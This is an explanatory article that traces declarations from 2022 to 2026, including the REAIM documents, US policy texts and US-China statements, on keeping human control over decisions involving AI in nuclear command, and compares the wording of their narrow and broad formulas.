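# Human control over nuclear weapons decisions in REAIM and other military AI declarations

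## Nuclear command and the American, British and French commitment of 2022

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five of them as "nuclear-weapon states": the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The other four are India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Since 2022, several of the nine have declared that humans, not artificial intelligence (AI), must control decisions to use these weapons. None of the international texts on this subject is legally binding.

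Much of the declarations' wording on nuclear weapons comes from *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to the NPT review conference in August 2022. The three governments undertook to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing ...", where employment means use. This broad formula covers the steps before and after a decision as well as the decision itself, and a summit on military AI in Seoul repeated it two years later. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents adopted a narrow formula, which covers human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

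The paper appeared five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and its sponsors used it partly to contrast their own conduct with Russia's nuclear threats. It does not mention AI, but American officials made the connection. In *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, Alexandra Bell (2024) of the State Department called the sentence a "clear red line" on AI and automation. Bell was concerned about miscalculation and escalation, and argued that a public promise gives other states some assurance about how a government will adopt a new technology. The idea had circulated in Washington since 2021, when a national commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The commission's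 wording covered only authorisation, and the 2022 paper went a good deal further.

### From the first warning to the launch

How much further the commitment reaches depends on what happens between a warning and a launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures that warn of attack, inform leaders, and carry and authenticate orders. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, says NC3 must ensure that weapons are launched only when the proper authority orders it. Most public information is about the American system.

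The chain begins with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine and radars that track the object once it rises into view. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current American early warning as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking a possible launch and human operators interpreting the data.

Those operators then have to assess whether the track is a missile and, if so, whether the launch is an attack. A test launch and an attack can look alike at first. Telling them apart takes knowledge of the political and military situation, which Agahi thinks an AI system may lack.

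If the warning still looks real, officers brief the president. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes a consultation with senior military commanders and, depending on the crisis, with allies. How long this could last is disputed. The *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2022) held that there would be time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. The United States keeps the ability to launch while an attack is under way but, according to the review, does not rely on doing so. A president considering such a launch would have minutes to decide, with little information except the sensor data and the officers' interpretation of it.

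The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) noted that in practically every nuclear-armed state, the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons appears to rest with a single leader. In Britain, only the Prime Minister has this authority.

An American president would send the order from the White House Situation Room or, when away, through the "football". This bag, which an aide carries, weighs more than 40 pounds and holds communications equipment and a booklet of attack plans. Staff at a command centre must confirm that the order came from the president. The order goes out to the forces as an Emergency Action Message, a technical term used in the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025).

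Crews with the missiles, submarines and bombers check that the message is valid and carry out the launch steps. Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, treats this last stage as measurable. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) quotes the command's definition of the measure as "the probability that crews will receive a valid Emergency Action Message" and then do everything needed to commit a weapon. By that measure, a crew that hesitates makes the system less reliable. Planners can therefore calculate how much reliability the system loses by keeping people at the end of the chain.

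AI could be used at almost any of these points, but the projects that Agahi describes concern the earliest ones. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Other proposed systems would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or search sensor readings for unusual patterns that suggest a broken instrument. All of these are decision-support systems, which gather, sort or interpret information for a person who makes the decision.

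### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental ballistic missile, and four more reports followed. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was the duty officer at the command centre, Serpukhov-15. Protocol required him to pass the warning up the chain immediately, but he suspected a fault and waited for other evidence of an attack. When none came, he correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites' orbits had put them at an angle where sunlight on high clouds registered as the flare of missile engines.

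The decision to launch belonged to the Soviet leadership, several steps above Petrov. If he had reported the alarm as genuine, a human would still have decided whether to fire, but on the basis of a false satellite reading. The narrow formula would not have prevented a nuclear war that began this way.

The broad formula covers Petrov's case better, since his job was to inform the decision. But it keeps a human in the post without protecting that person's judgement. Petrov too knew only what instruments showed him, but he could compare one source with another and had the nerve to wait. AI could have helped or hindered him. Software that recognised the glint as a sensor fault would have prevented the alarm. Software that merged satellite and radar data into a single high-confidence score might have removed the comparison he relied on, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's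 output without checking it enough, would have made the score harder to question.

### The wording of the joint paper

The commitment to human control is the seventh of nine measures the paper lists for reducing nuclear risk. The fifth and sixth also bear on human control. In the fifth, the three governments promise procedures that allow leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. In the sixth, they promise to keep their weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. The fifth measure may matter as much as the seventh, because a person who has full control but no time to think is not much of a safeguard.

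The word "informing" makes the sentence broad. In the chain of command, it covers the sensors, the assessment of a warning (the kind of job Petrov had) and the briefing of the leader. "Executing" covers authentication, transmission and the work of the crews. On a natural reading, it rules out a device that launches by itself once it loses contact with the leadership, even if a leader switched it on beforehand.

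The promise covers only "critical" actions, which the paper does not list, so each government can decide for itself which actions qualify. A satellite's first detection of a heat plume is surely critical to informing a president, yet no person takes part in it. The three governments can hardly have meant to forbid their own satellites, so human involvement at the later assessment must be enough. Filters of the Northrop Grumman kind are harder to classify. If such software discarded the track of a real missile as false before any operator saw it, the software would have determined what the president was told. The wording does not make clear whether discarding the track counts as a critical action.

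"Sovereign" means that the decision belongs to each state. The three powers do not pool their arsenals, and the word prevents a joint text from implying that they do, or that outsiders may have a say in how any of them organises command. The phrase "control and involvement" requires more than a person watching a screen. That person would be involved, but control implies the power to stop or change what is happening.

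The paper required no one to do anything new. Its commitment opens with "Consistent with long-standing policy" and uses the verb "maintain", so the governments were declaring that they already complied. They gave other states no way to check this. They also did not exclude AI from NC3, where it may sort data, flag threats or even recommend options as long as people stay in control. Bell spoke of a red line but, in the same speech, welcomed AI that could give decision-makers better information. The nearest thing to a test was the independent "Failsafe" review that Congress had ordered of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons and related systems. Bell expected its findings to guide investment and policy.

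The United States also urged China and Russia to make the same promise. In 2023 its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, proposed that all five nuclear-weapon states keep a "human in the loop" of nuclear command. A system with a human in the loop cannot complete a given action until a person acts or approves. Bell reported that by July 2024 the five states had not reached consensus on moving ahead with this or Sullivan's other proposals.

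### British, American and French versions

In June 2022, some weeks before the joint paper, Britain promised in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy that "human political control" of its nuclear weapons would continue at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The ministerial statement to Parliament that launched the strategy, recorded in Hansard, listed strategic deterrence among the policy challenges that military AI raises.

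This sentence names AI and allows for its presence in the nuclear forces. Britain guarantees political control, which most naturally means the Prime Minister's authority over use. An AI system that shaped what the Prime Minister was told would not obviously break that promise, though it might well break the joint one. Ministers have kept to the British wording, which Luke Pollard, a defence minister, repeated almost exactly in an answer reported by the UK Defence Journal. The journal also reported that when Lord West of Spithead asked about AI in nuclear command, another minister, Lord Coaker, confirmed that research on AI was under way and that only the Prime Minister could authorise use. He declined to go further because government policy is not to discuss command and control in detail, so Parliament has no means to test the assurance.

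The American version, in the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, follows the joint paper closely. It commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". Unlike the joint paper, it specifies the president as the decision-maker and covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. It also replaces "control and involvement" with "in the loop", a phrase the Pentagon had defined in 2012 for weapons whose operators must select and authorise specific targets. That definition fits a launch crew well enough, but it is little help with an analyst reading a warning display, who has no target to authorise and whose danger is a mistaken belief. The commitment closes a passage on accidental and unauthorised launch, alongside assurances about redundant sensors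 and time to deliberate.

For France, the Arms Control Association's survey cites the joint paper, the Seoul document and a national report for the 2026 NPT review conference. The report refers to the 2022 commitment under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. The survey lists separate national wording for the United States and Britain but not for France, so it shows no French wording that dilutes the joint commitment.

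### American restatements under Biden and Trump

Officials have often shortened the commitment when speaking about it. In May 2024, Paul Dean of the State Department urged China and Russia to match it, and The Japan Times (2024) summarised it as a commitment that only humans, never AI, would make decisions on deploying nuclear weapons. That summary omits the word "informing", which appears in the 2022 text.

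The commitment reappeared in its most forceful version to date in October 2024, when President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, together with a framework that sorts government uses of AI into categories. Liang (2024) explains in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that agencies could seek waivers from the safeguards on high-impact uses, but not from the list of prohibited ones. That list included using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This turned a diplomatic statement into an instruction to American agencies, though it is still executive policy, which a later president can withdraw.

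Congress put a related principle into law in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear employment. A statute is harder to undo than a memorandum, but this principle covers only the execution of the President's decisions, not the sensors, assessment and briefing that inform them.

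The Trump administration has kept the commitment. On 31 October 2025, France delivered a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) at the United Nations on behalf of all three powers, explaining why they had not supported a new resolution on AI in nuclear command. The statement repeated the 2022 sentence in full. The United States referred other delegations to it in its own *Explanation of vote* (2025) the same day. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), attributes the broad formula only to France and Britain, which could give the false impression that Washington had abandoned it.

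American wording has nonetheless kept shifting. In February 2026, during a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its model Claude, a senior defence official said that policy still required a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). This wording is close to the narrow formula. In the same article, Dean, by then at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, objected that having a human in the loop was not the only issue, and asked how far AI would affect the human decision.

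The administration's national report for the 2026 NPT review conference restored the missing half. In the report, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, the administration promises always to keep a human "in the loop" for both "informing" and "executing" the president's decisions about starting or ending nuclear use. But the report omits the words "all actions critical to". The omission can be read as widening the commitment, since it is no longer limited to critical actions, or as loosening it, since a single person somewhere in the process of informing the president might satisfy it. The difference could matter soon. In August 2026 the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the Pentagon was planning new guidance on nuclear employment, with more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. A president with more such options to weigh would probably need more analysis beforehand,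 and decision-support software is an obvious candidate for that work.

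## The nuclear sentence in the US declaration and the REAIM documents, 2023–2026

The broad formula reached a much larger group of states in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, which continued in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Each summit produced a document for governments to endorse. The United States also launched its own declaration at the first summit and revised it nine months later. Only two of these five texts contain the sentence on nuclear weapons.

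| Text and date | Nuclear wording | Endorsers | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | None | 57 governments by one count, more than 60 by another | The United States, China, France and the UK endorsed; India and Israel did not; Russia had no invitation |
| US Political Declaration, first version, February 2023 | Broad formula: "States should maintain human control and involvement" | None announced by October 2023 | Proposed by the United States alone |
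| US Political Declaration, revised version, November 2023 | None; clause removed | 46 at the launch, including the United States; 58 by November 2024 | The United States, France and the UK endorsed; Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel had not by early 2024 |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Broad formula: "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" | Nearly 60 at the close; more than 60 later | The United States, France, the UK and Pakistan endorsed; China attended but did not endorse |
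| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | None | 35 at the summit; 40 by 26 February; 45 on Spain's later list | France, the UK and Pakistan endorsed; the United States and China did not |

### Two texts in The Hague

Much of the summit's own document, the Call to Action (Government of the Netherlands, 2023), concerns further discussion among states, companies, universities and civil society. It has no nuclear clause, so *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a survey for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, classes it with texts on military AI in general. In the passage closest to the subject, governments promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" involving military AI (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control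 nuclear weapons use, officials say*). Accountability is a weaker requirement than control, since a commander may have to answer for what a machine did without having had any chance to stop it.

China endorsed the Call to Action, along with the United States, France and Britain. The hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law, counted 57 endorsing governments and noted that India and Israel were not among them. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra, gave a higher figure in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), saying that more than 60 countries had already endorsed the text.

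On the summit's last day, the State Department released its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of twelve measures. One measure repeated the sentence from the 2022 working paper by France, Britain and the United States, with "we will maintain" changed to "States should maintain". The change turned a promise by three governments about their own forces into a recommendation to every state, including the more than 180 that have no nuclear weapons.

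The clause, like the 2022 wording, did not rule out AI under human control. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* therefore overstated it by describing it as a call for AI to have no involvement in nuclear weapons employment.

### Why the clause left the American declaration

By October 2023 the United States had announced no endorsers, according to the journal article. The nuclear clause may have contributed little to this. Many states wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and disliked the idea of voluntary guidelines. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

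American officials were still promoting the clause that September. During the high-level week of the UN General Assembly, Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, said in an interview for VOA's *The Road to Responsible AI in the Military Arena* that a human had to be involved in any use of nuclear weapons. She wanted countries without nuclear weapons to adopt the principle too, because broad support could make it "a real norm for all countries".

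The revised declaration appeared in November without the clause. Jenkins gave the official reason at a launch event on 13 November. According to Su and colleagues, she said consultations with allies had suggested that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". This account leaves out which allies had doubts and what the doubts were.

Other officials who discussed the declaration did not explain why the clause was removed. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, went through the new text paragraph by paragraph without mentioning the missing clause, although Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped to develop the declaration. In January 2024, an interviewer asked Michael Horowitz, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, about AI in nuclear command. According to the transcript in CSIS's *The State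 of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Horowitz pointed to the Nuclear Posture Review and invited all nuclear-armed states to make the same commitment, but did not discuss why the declaration no longer contained it.

According to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024), many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. A government that endorses rules for the responsible use of a weapon can seem to accept that a responsible use exists. The rule in this case also referred to "sovereign decisions" on nuclear employment, and it appeared in a list of measures meant to keep military AI within international humanitarian law. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers it extremely doubtful that any use of nuclear weapons could comply with that law.

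Depp names no government or official as the source for this, so it is an inference, though a good one. It fits the official account, because most American allies have no nuclear weapons. It also fits the list of endorsers in the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which includes Austria, Ireland and Malta, all parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Britain and France also endorsed the declaration, but they are unlikely to have objected to a sentence they had helped to write. The timing suggests that the United States gave up the clause reluctantly, since Jenkins was recommending it to non-nuclear states less than two months before the launch.

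Without the clause, the declaration gathered support quickly. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 31 endorsing countries on 1 November, and the State Department listed 45 besides the United States at the launch. Horowitz gave a total of 51 in January 2024, and Su and colleagues gave 58 by November 2024. The removal was not the only change that could account for the increase. Kahn (2024) explains in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* that the negotiators also reworked much of the other wording and reduced the number of measures from twelve to ten.

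The revised declaration is still somewhat relevant to nuclear command. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" includes decision-support systems and software that combines intelligence and surveillance data, which fits much of the software proposed for early warning. Endorsing states agree that senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications", that testing should be rigorous, and that training should reduce automation bias, which the February version did not mention. For an officer assessing a possible launch, that training could matter as much as a general commitment to human control. However, none of the ten measures identifies a step in nuclear command that a person must perform.

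Kahn proposed that the nuclear powers make a separate commitment and thought it could be "an easy win". Depp suggested pursuing it through the regular talks among the five nuclear-weapon states, and then with India, Pakistan and Israel. The five had still not agreed to it by July 2024, and the sentence reappeared in the REAIM process instead.

### Paragraph 5 of the Seoul Blueprint

The second summit met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore as co-hosts. It produced the Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024), whose twenty paragraphs cover subjects ranging from data governance to help for developing countries. The fifth paragraph, on weapons of mass destruction, combines several subjects that the American declaration had kept apart or left out.

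The paragraph opens with proliferation. States and other participants should stress the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction to states or to "non-state actors including terrorist groups". They should also emphasise that AI supports disarmament and arms control and does not hinder them. The paragraph then turns to nuclear command, where it is "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" for the critical actions that the 2022 paper covered. The rest of the 2022 wording follows unchanged, including "sovereign decisions". The paragraph ends with the qualification "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

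In diplomatic drafting, "without prejudice to" means that nobody may use the sentence as an argument against the goal that follows. A government could therefore endorse human control over nuclear weapons without appearing to accept that the weapons should exist indefinitely. The phrase directly addresses the objection that Depp described, and it is the best evidence in the texts that such an objection had mattered. The evidence is indirect, because similar language is common in disarmament diplomacy and might have been included routinely. The qualification places little burden on the nuclear-armed states, since it sets no date for disarmament and requires no reductions.

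The opening on proliferation probably helped in a similar way, because it put human control among aims that non-nuclear states already supported. The 2022 paper had presented human control as one of the "responsible practices" of three nuclear powers.

The wording agreed in Seoul changed the verb again and weakened the commitment. The three powers had promised to maintain control, and the February 2023 declaration had recommended that states do so. In Seoul, governments agreed that maintaining control was crucial, but did not say who should maintain it. A nuclear-armed state that endorses the Blueprint therefore stops a little short of making a promise about its own forces. The change makes no practical difference for states without nuclear weapons, such as Austria or Kenya.

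The Blueprint nevertheless set a higher standard for nuclear command than for other military AI. It requires both human control and human involvement in every critical nuclear action, whereas elsewhere it requires "appropriate" human involvement and leaves each government to decide how much that is. It also states that personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what an AI system produces. If a government applied that to early-warning software, an operator would need to know why the system had classed a track as a missile, and a confidence score alone would not be enough. But the governments set no test for any of this. *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, criticised the Blueprint for having neither guidance on implementation nor an institution to support it.

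Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Blueprint when the summit closed, according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*, and the total later passed 60. Four of them, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons. Pakistan's endorsement was the main gain. Six months earlier, Depp had written that Pakistan, like India and Israel, had made no statement about human control of nuclear weapons.

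### China's refusal

GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that Russia was again not invited. China was among the nearly 100 countries that took part in Seoul, but it did not endorse the Blueprint. Fortune ran an Agence France-Presse report under the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The headline is misleading because the Blueprint is not a ban and the nuclear sentence is only part of one of its twenty paragraphs. Governments had to endorse the whole text or none of it.

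Su and colleagues record no Chinese explanation, and none seems to have become public, so China's motive has to be inferred. China had endorsed the 2023 Call to Action, which did not mention nuclear weapons. Two months after Seoul, President Xi Jinping accepted the narrow formula in a meeting with President Biden in Lima, so China was evidently willing to say that humans should decide on nuclear use. It may have disliked extending the principle to everything that informs and executes the decision, because that would invite questions about its warning and command systems.

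China also did not endorse the 2026 A Coruña document, which had no nuclear wording. Objections to the nuclear sentence may have kept China from endorsing the 2024 document, but they cannot explain why it did not endorse this one.

### The Global Commission's proposal for a binding agreement

After the first summit, the Netherlands set up a Global Commission to develop norms for military AI. In September 2025 the commission published its final report, *Responsible by Design*. One of the report's five core recommendations was a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

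The proposed treaty went far beyond anything governments had accepted in legal form. Its scope, as RSIS summarises it, was closer to the narrow formula, because it concerned only the authorisation of nuclear use. A state could comply by guaranteeing that its leader alone gives the order, which nearly all nuclear-armed states appear to do already. Such a treaty would rule out a machine with launch authority and make that rule harder for a later government to abandon, but it would do little for an officer in Petrov's position, who has to judge whether a warning of attack is real.

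Governments did not take up the proposal at A Coruña in February 2026. In Pathways to Action, the REAIM summit document, they "take note of" the commission's report and its recommendations, which acknowledges them without agreeing to them. They also highlight the report's emphasis on responsible design, risk-based governance and oversight. By RSIS's count, they adopted two of the five core recommendations, on law and ethics and on national policies for human responsibility. They left out the binding nuclear agreement, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts.

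### A Coruña without the nuclear sentence

The Pathways omit both the Seoul sentence and the commission's treaty. Their general rule is that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The amount of human involvement should depend on factors such as the task, the system's abilities, and its users' training and fatigue. This is more practical than the Blueprint, and tired operators are a real concern in a warning centre that works around the clock. But it lets each government decide how much involvement is appropriate, whereas the broad formula does not leave that choice to governments for critical nuclear actions.

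The endorsing states also recommend audit trails, incident reports, testing for defined uses, and arrangements for communicating in a crisis, which would be useful in nuclear command if a government chose to apply them there. After a false alarm, for example, investigators could use a record of what the warning system displayed and how the operator responded to find out whether the operator had exercised any judgement.

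Leaving the nuclear sentence out of the Pathways did not cancel what governments had accepted in Seoul. The Pathways expressly build on the Call to Action and the Blueprint, and state that it is time to put the principles of both into practice. France, Britain and Pakistan, which endorsed both the Blueprint and the Pathways, have therefore not withdrawn from the nuclear sentence.

Only 35 of the 85 states that attended the summit endorsed the Pathways there. The total had reached 40 by 26 February, according to RSIS. The undated list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which was online by July, has 45 names. Neither the United States nor China is on it, making this the first REAIM document that both declined to endorse. RSIS links the loss of momentum to worsening relations between Washington and Beijing, and to disputes between the United States and Europe over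 Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies.

### Do nuclear-armed states resist the sentence?

RSIS gives a separate explanation for the missing nuclear language, which it finds unsurprising. It expects states with nuclear weapons to reject any limits on how they deploy these weapons, and it adds that none of these states voted for the 2025 UN resolution on the subject.

This explanation fits the commission's treaty, because a binding agreement would impose a condition and no nuclear-armed state has offered to accept one on this point. But it does not account well for the removal of the Seoul sentence. The United States, Britain and France wrote that sentence, accepted it again in Seoul and repeated it at the UN in October 2025, less than four months before A Coruña. Pakistan also accepted it in Seoul. All the nuclear-armed states that endorsed the Pathways had therefore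 already endorsed the stronger wording, and it is hard to see why they would have insisted on removing it.

Other explanations fit at least as well. The hosts may have left the sentence out to try to win back China, which did not work. Non-nuclear states may have renewed the objection that Depp described, particularly after the argument at the UN. Or the drafters may have seen no need to repeat a principle from Seoul in a document about implementation. This last explanation is the simplest, and there is some support for it in the text, where governments carry the earlier principles forward without listing them again. But it does not explain why the drafters included warnings about artificial general intelligence and not a sentence on nuclear weapons.

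The drafting history could settle the question. If an early draft of the Pathways contained the sentence, the comments on that draft would show who wanted it removed. If no draft contained it, the hosts made the choice before the negotiations began. Neither the drafts nor a negotiator's account appears to be public. The American declaration has the same gap, and Jenkins's remark about consultations with allies is still the only official explanation for it.

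## Understandings between the United States and China, 2024–2026

Two months after declining to endorse the Seoul Blueprint, China agreed to a narrower commitment with the United States. When President Biden and President Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's official summary. MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made this statement before.

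### From Woodside to Lima

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, proposed in 2023 that all five nuclear-weapon states keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear weapons. That November, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed to work together on AI safety and risk, but their agreement did not cover nuclear weapons. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the talks ended without a joint statement.

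In July 2024 China ended its talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risk, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. That reason, which is unrelated to AI or command systems, suggests that China's willingness to discuss nuclear risk depended partly on its wider relationship with the United States. China does not seem to have said publicly why it held back on human control, but the wider relationship may also help to explain that.

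In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether China had changed its position since Seoul, and he declined to speak for Beijing. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said, according to the White House transcript. "We had this agreement today." China may not have needed to change its position, because the Lima sentence omits the informing and executing of decisions, which the Seoul text covered. The United States still held to the broad formula. It is not publicly known whether American negotiators asked China to accept it.

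The sentence does not mention AI, although the sentences before and after it do. The one after it calls for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", so the presidents expected development to continue. Their wording is also weaker than the promise in the 2022 paper, because they affirmed only a need to maintain human control.

### One warning system under the two formulas

Sullivan presented the statement as a step in nuclear risk reduction, which he described as practices that help countries avoid "mistake and miscalculation". But mistakes can enter the chain of command long before anyone decides to use a weapon.

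A hypothetical AI system combines satellite and radar data, classifies each missile launch as harmless or as an attack, and recommends a response to a president, who makes the decision. It detects 99 per cent of real attacks and mistakes one harmless launch in 1,000 for an attack. If there are 300 harmless launches a year, it will raise a false alarm about once every three years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, it will correctly warn of one about once in a thousand years. Only about one warning in 300 would therefore be genuine.

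These figures are invented, but whenever real attacks are very rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. A real attack would be more likely in a severe crisis, and an experienced officer should judge how much more likely. The two formulas differ in whether they give that officer a role.

| Step | Narrow formula | Broad formula |
|---|---|---|
| Software classifies a launch as an attack | No requirement; the result can go straight to the president | An officer must be able to examine the result and overrule it |
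| Software ranks the possible responses | No requirement | Officers must be able to change the list, if the ranking is a critical action |
| The president chooses a response | A human must control the decision | A human must control the decision |
| Computers authenticate and send the order, and missiles launch | No requirement after the decision | People must control and take part in every critical step |

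The United States and China would both be keeping to the narrow formula even if the president received a false warning and a single recommended response and had four minutes to think, because the president would still have full control over the decision. The broad formula does not prohibit the software either, but it requires people with real authority at the steps before and after the president's decision.

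The narrow formula is harder to apply to a system that launches by itself under conditions a leader has set in advance. A government could argue that the leader made the decision when switching the system on. The better reading is that control over a decision includes the power to change one's mind when those conditions arise, but the Lima sentence does not rule out the looser reading. The broad formula leaves much less room for the government's argument.

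### A cheap promise and its uses

The Lima statement probably did not require either president to alter a procedure or cancel a project, since no public evidence suggests that either government planned to let a machine make the decision to use nuclear weapons. It included no means of checking compliance. Sullivan said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing over nuclear weapons to AI. Biden had only two months left in office, and Sullivan acknowledged that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance that it would carry the agreement forward.

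Sullivan defended the statement, saying that countries need to start with basic principles and build from there. He thought it would be dangerous in the long term if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything in those spaces". Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) made a similar argument. It said that the statement had reduced concern that major powers might automate launch decisions and, perhaps more importantly, that Lima had shown agreement was possible. It also described the statement as keeping AI "out of nuclear launch decisions". That goes too far, because a president who follows an AI recommendation still controls the decision.

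Both arguments can be right, because the critics are addressing what the statement requires and Sullivan what it might lead to. China's earlier reluctance supports Sullivan to some extent. If the sentence had been worthless to everyone, the two governments could have agreed on it at Woodside. China may have seen a real drawback in discussing its nuclear command with Washington, or it may have withheld its consent as a bargaining chip. In either case, China accepted the sentence in November, after breaking off nuclear risk talks in July.

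The defence is weaker if nothing follows Lima. Sullivan called it "the start of something that we hope can be carried forward", and said it was up to China whether to take further steps. The two countries' presidents first had opportunities to build on it at a summit in either capital in 2026, after Donald Trump had succeeded Biden.

### Beijing and Washington, May and September 2026

Before Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May, Chatham House suggested that he and Xi reaffirm the Lima commitment, discuss how AI errors and the way people work with AI could lead to escalation, and include AI-caused emergencies in their crisis communication procedures and exercises. It expected no agreement on the size of the two arsenals, since China had refused to discuss its own.

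The presidents do not appear to have taken up the suggestion about Lima. AI was among the technology issues they discussed only lightly, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more positive, crediting the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI.

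The two governments also gave different accounts of the nuclear discussions. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi and received "a very positive response", though he did not want to say that anyone had committed to anything. Davenport notes that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit. The White House reported that the presidents had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea, but Chinese statements affirmed neither point.

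Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced further understandings on AI. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list published by China's state news agency, Xinhua, includes a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The list does not mention human control of nuclear weapons.

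The American fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), called the same dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and described the same channel as one for "SI incidents". "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use this term, but Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout.

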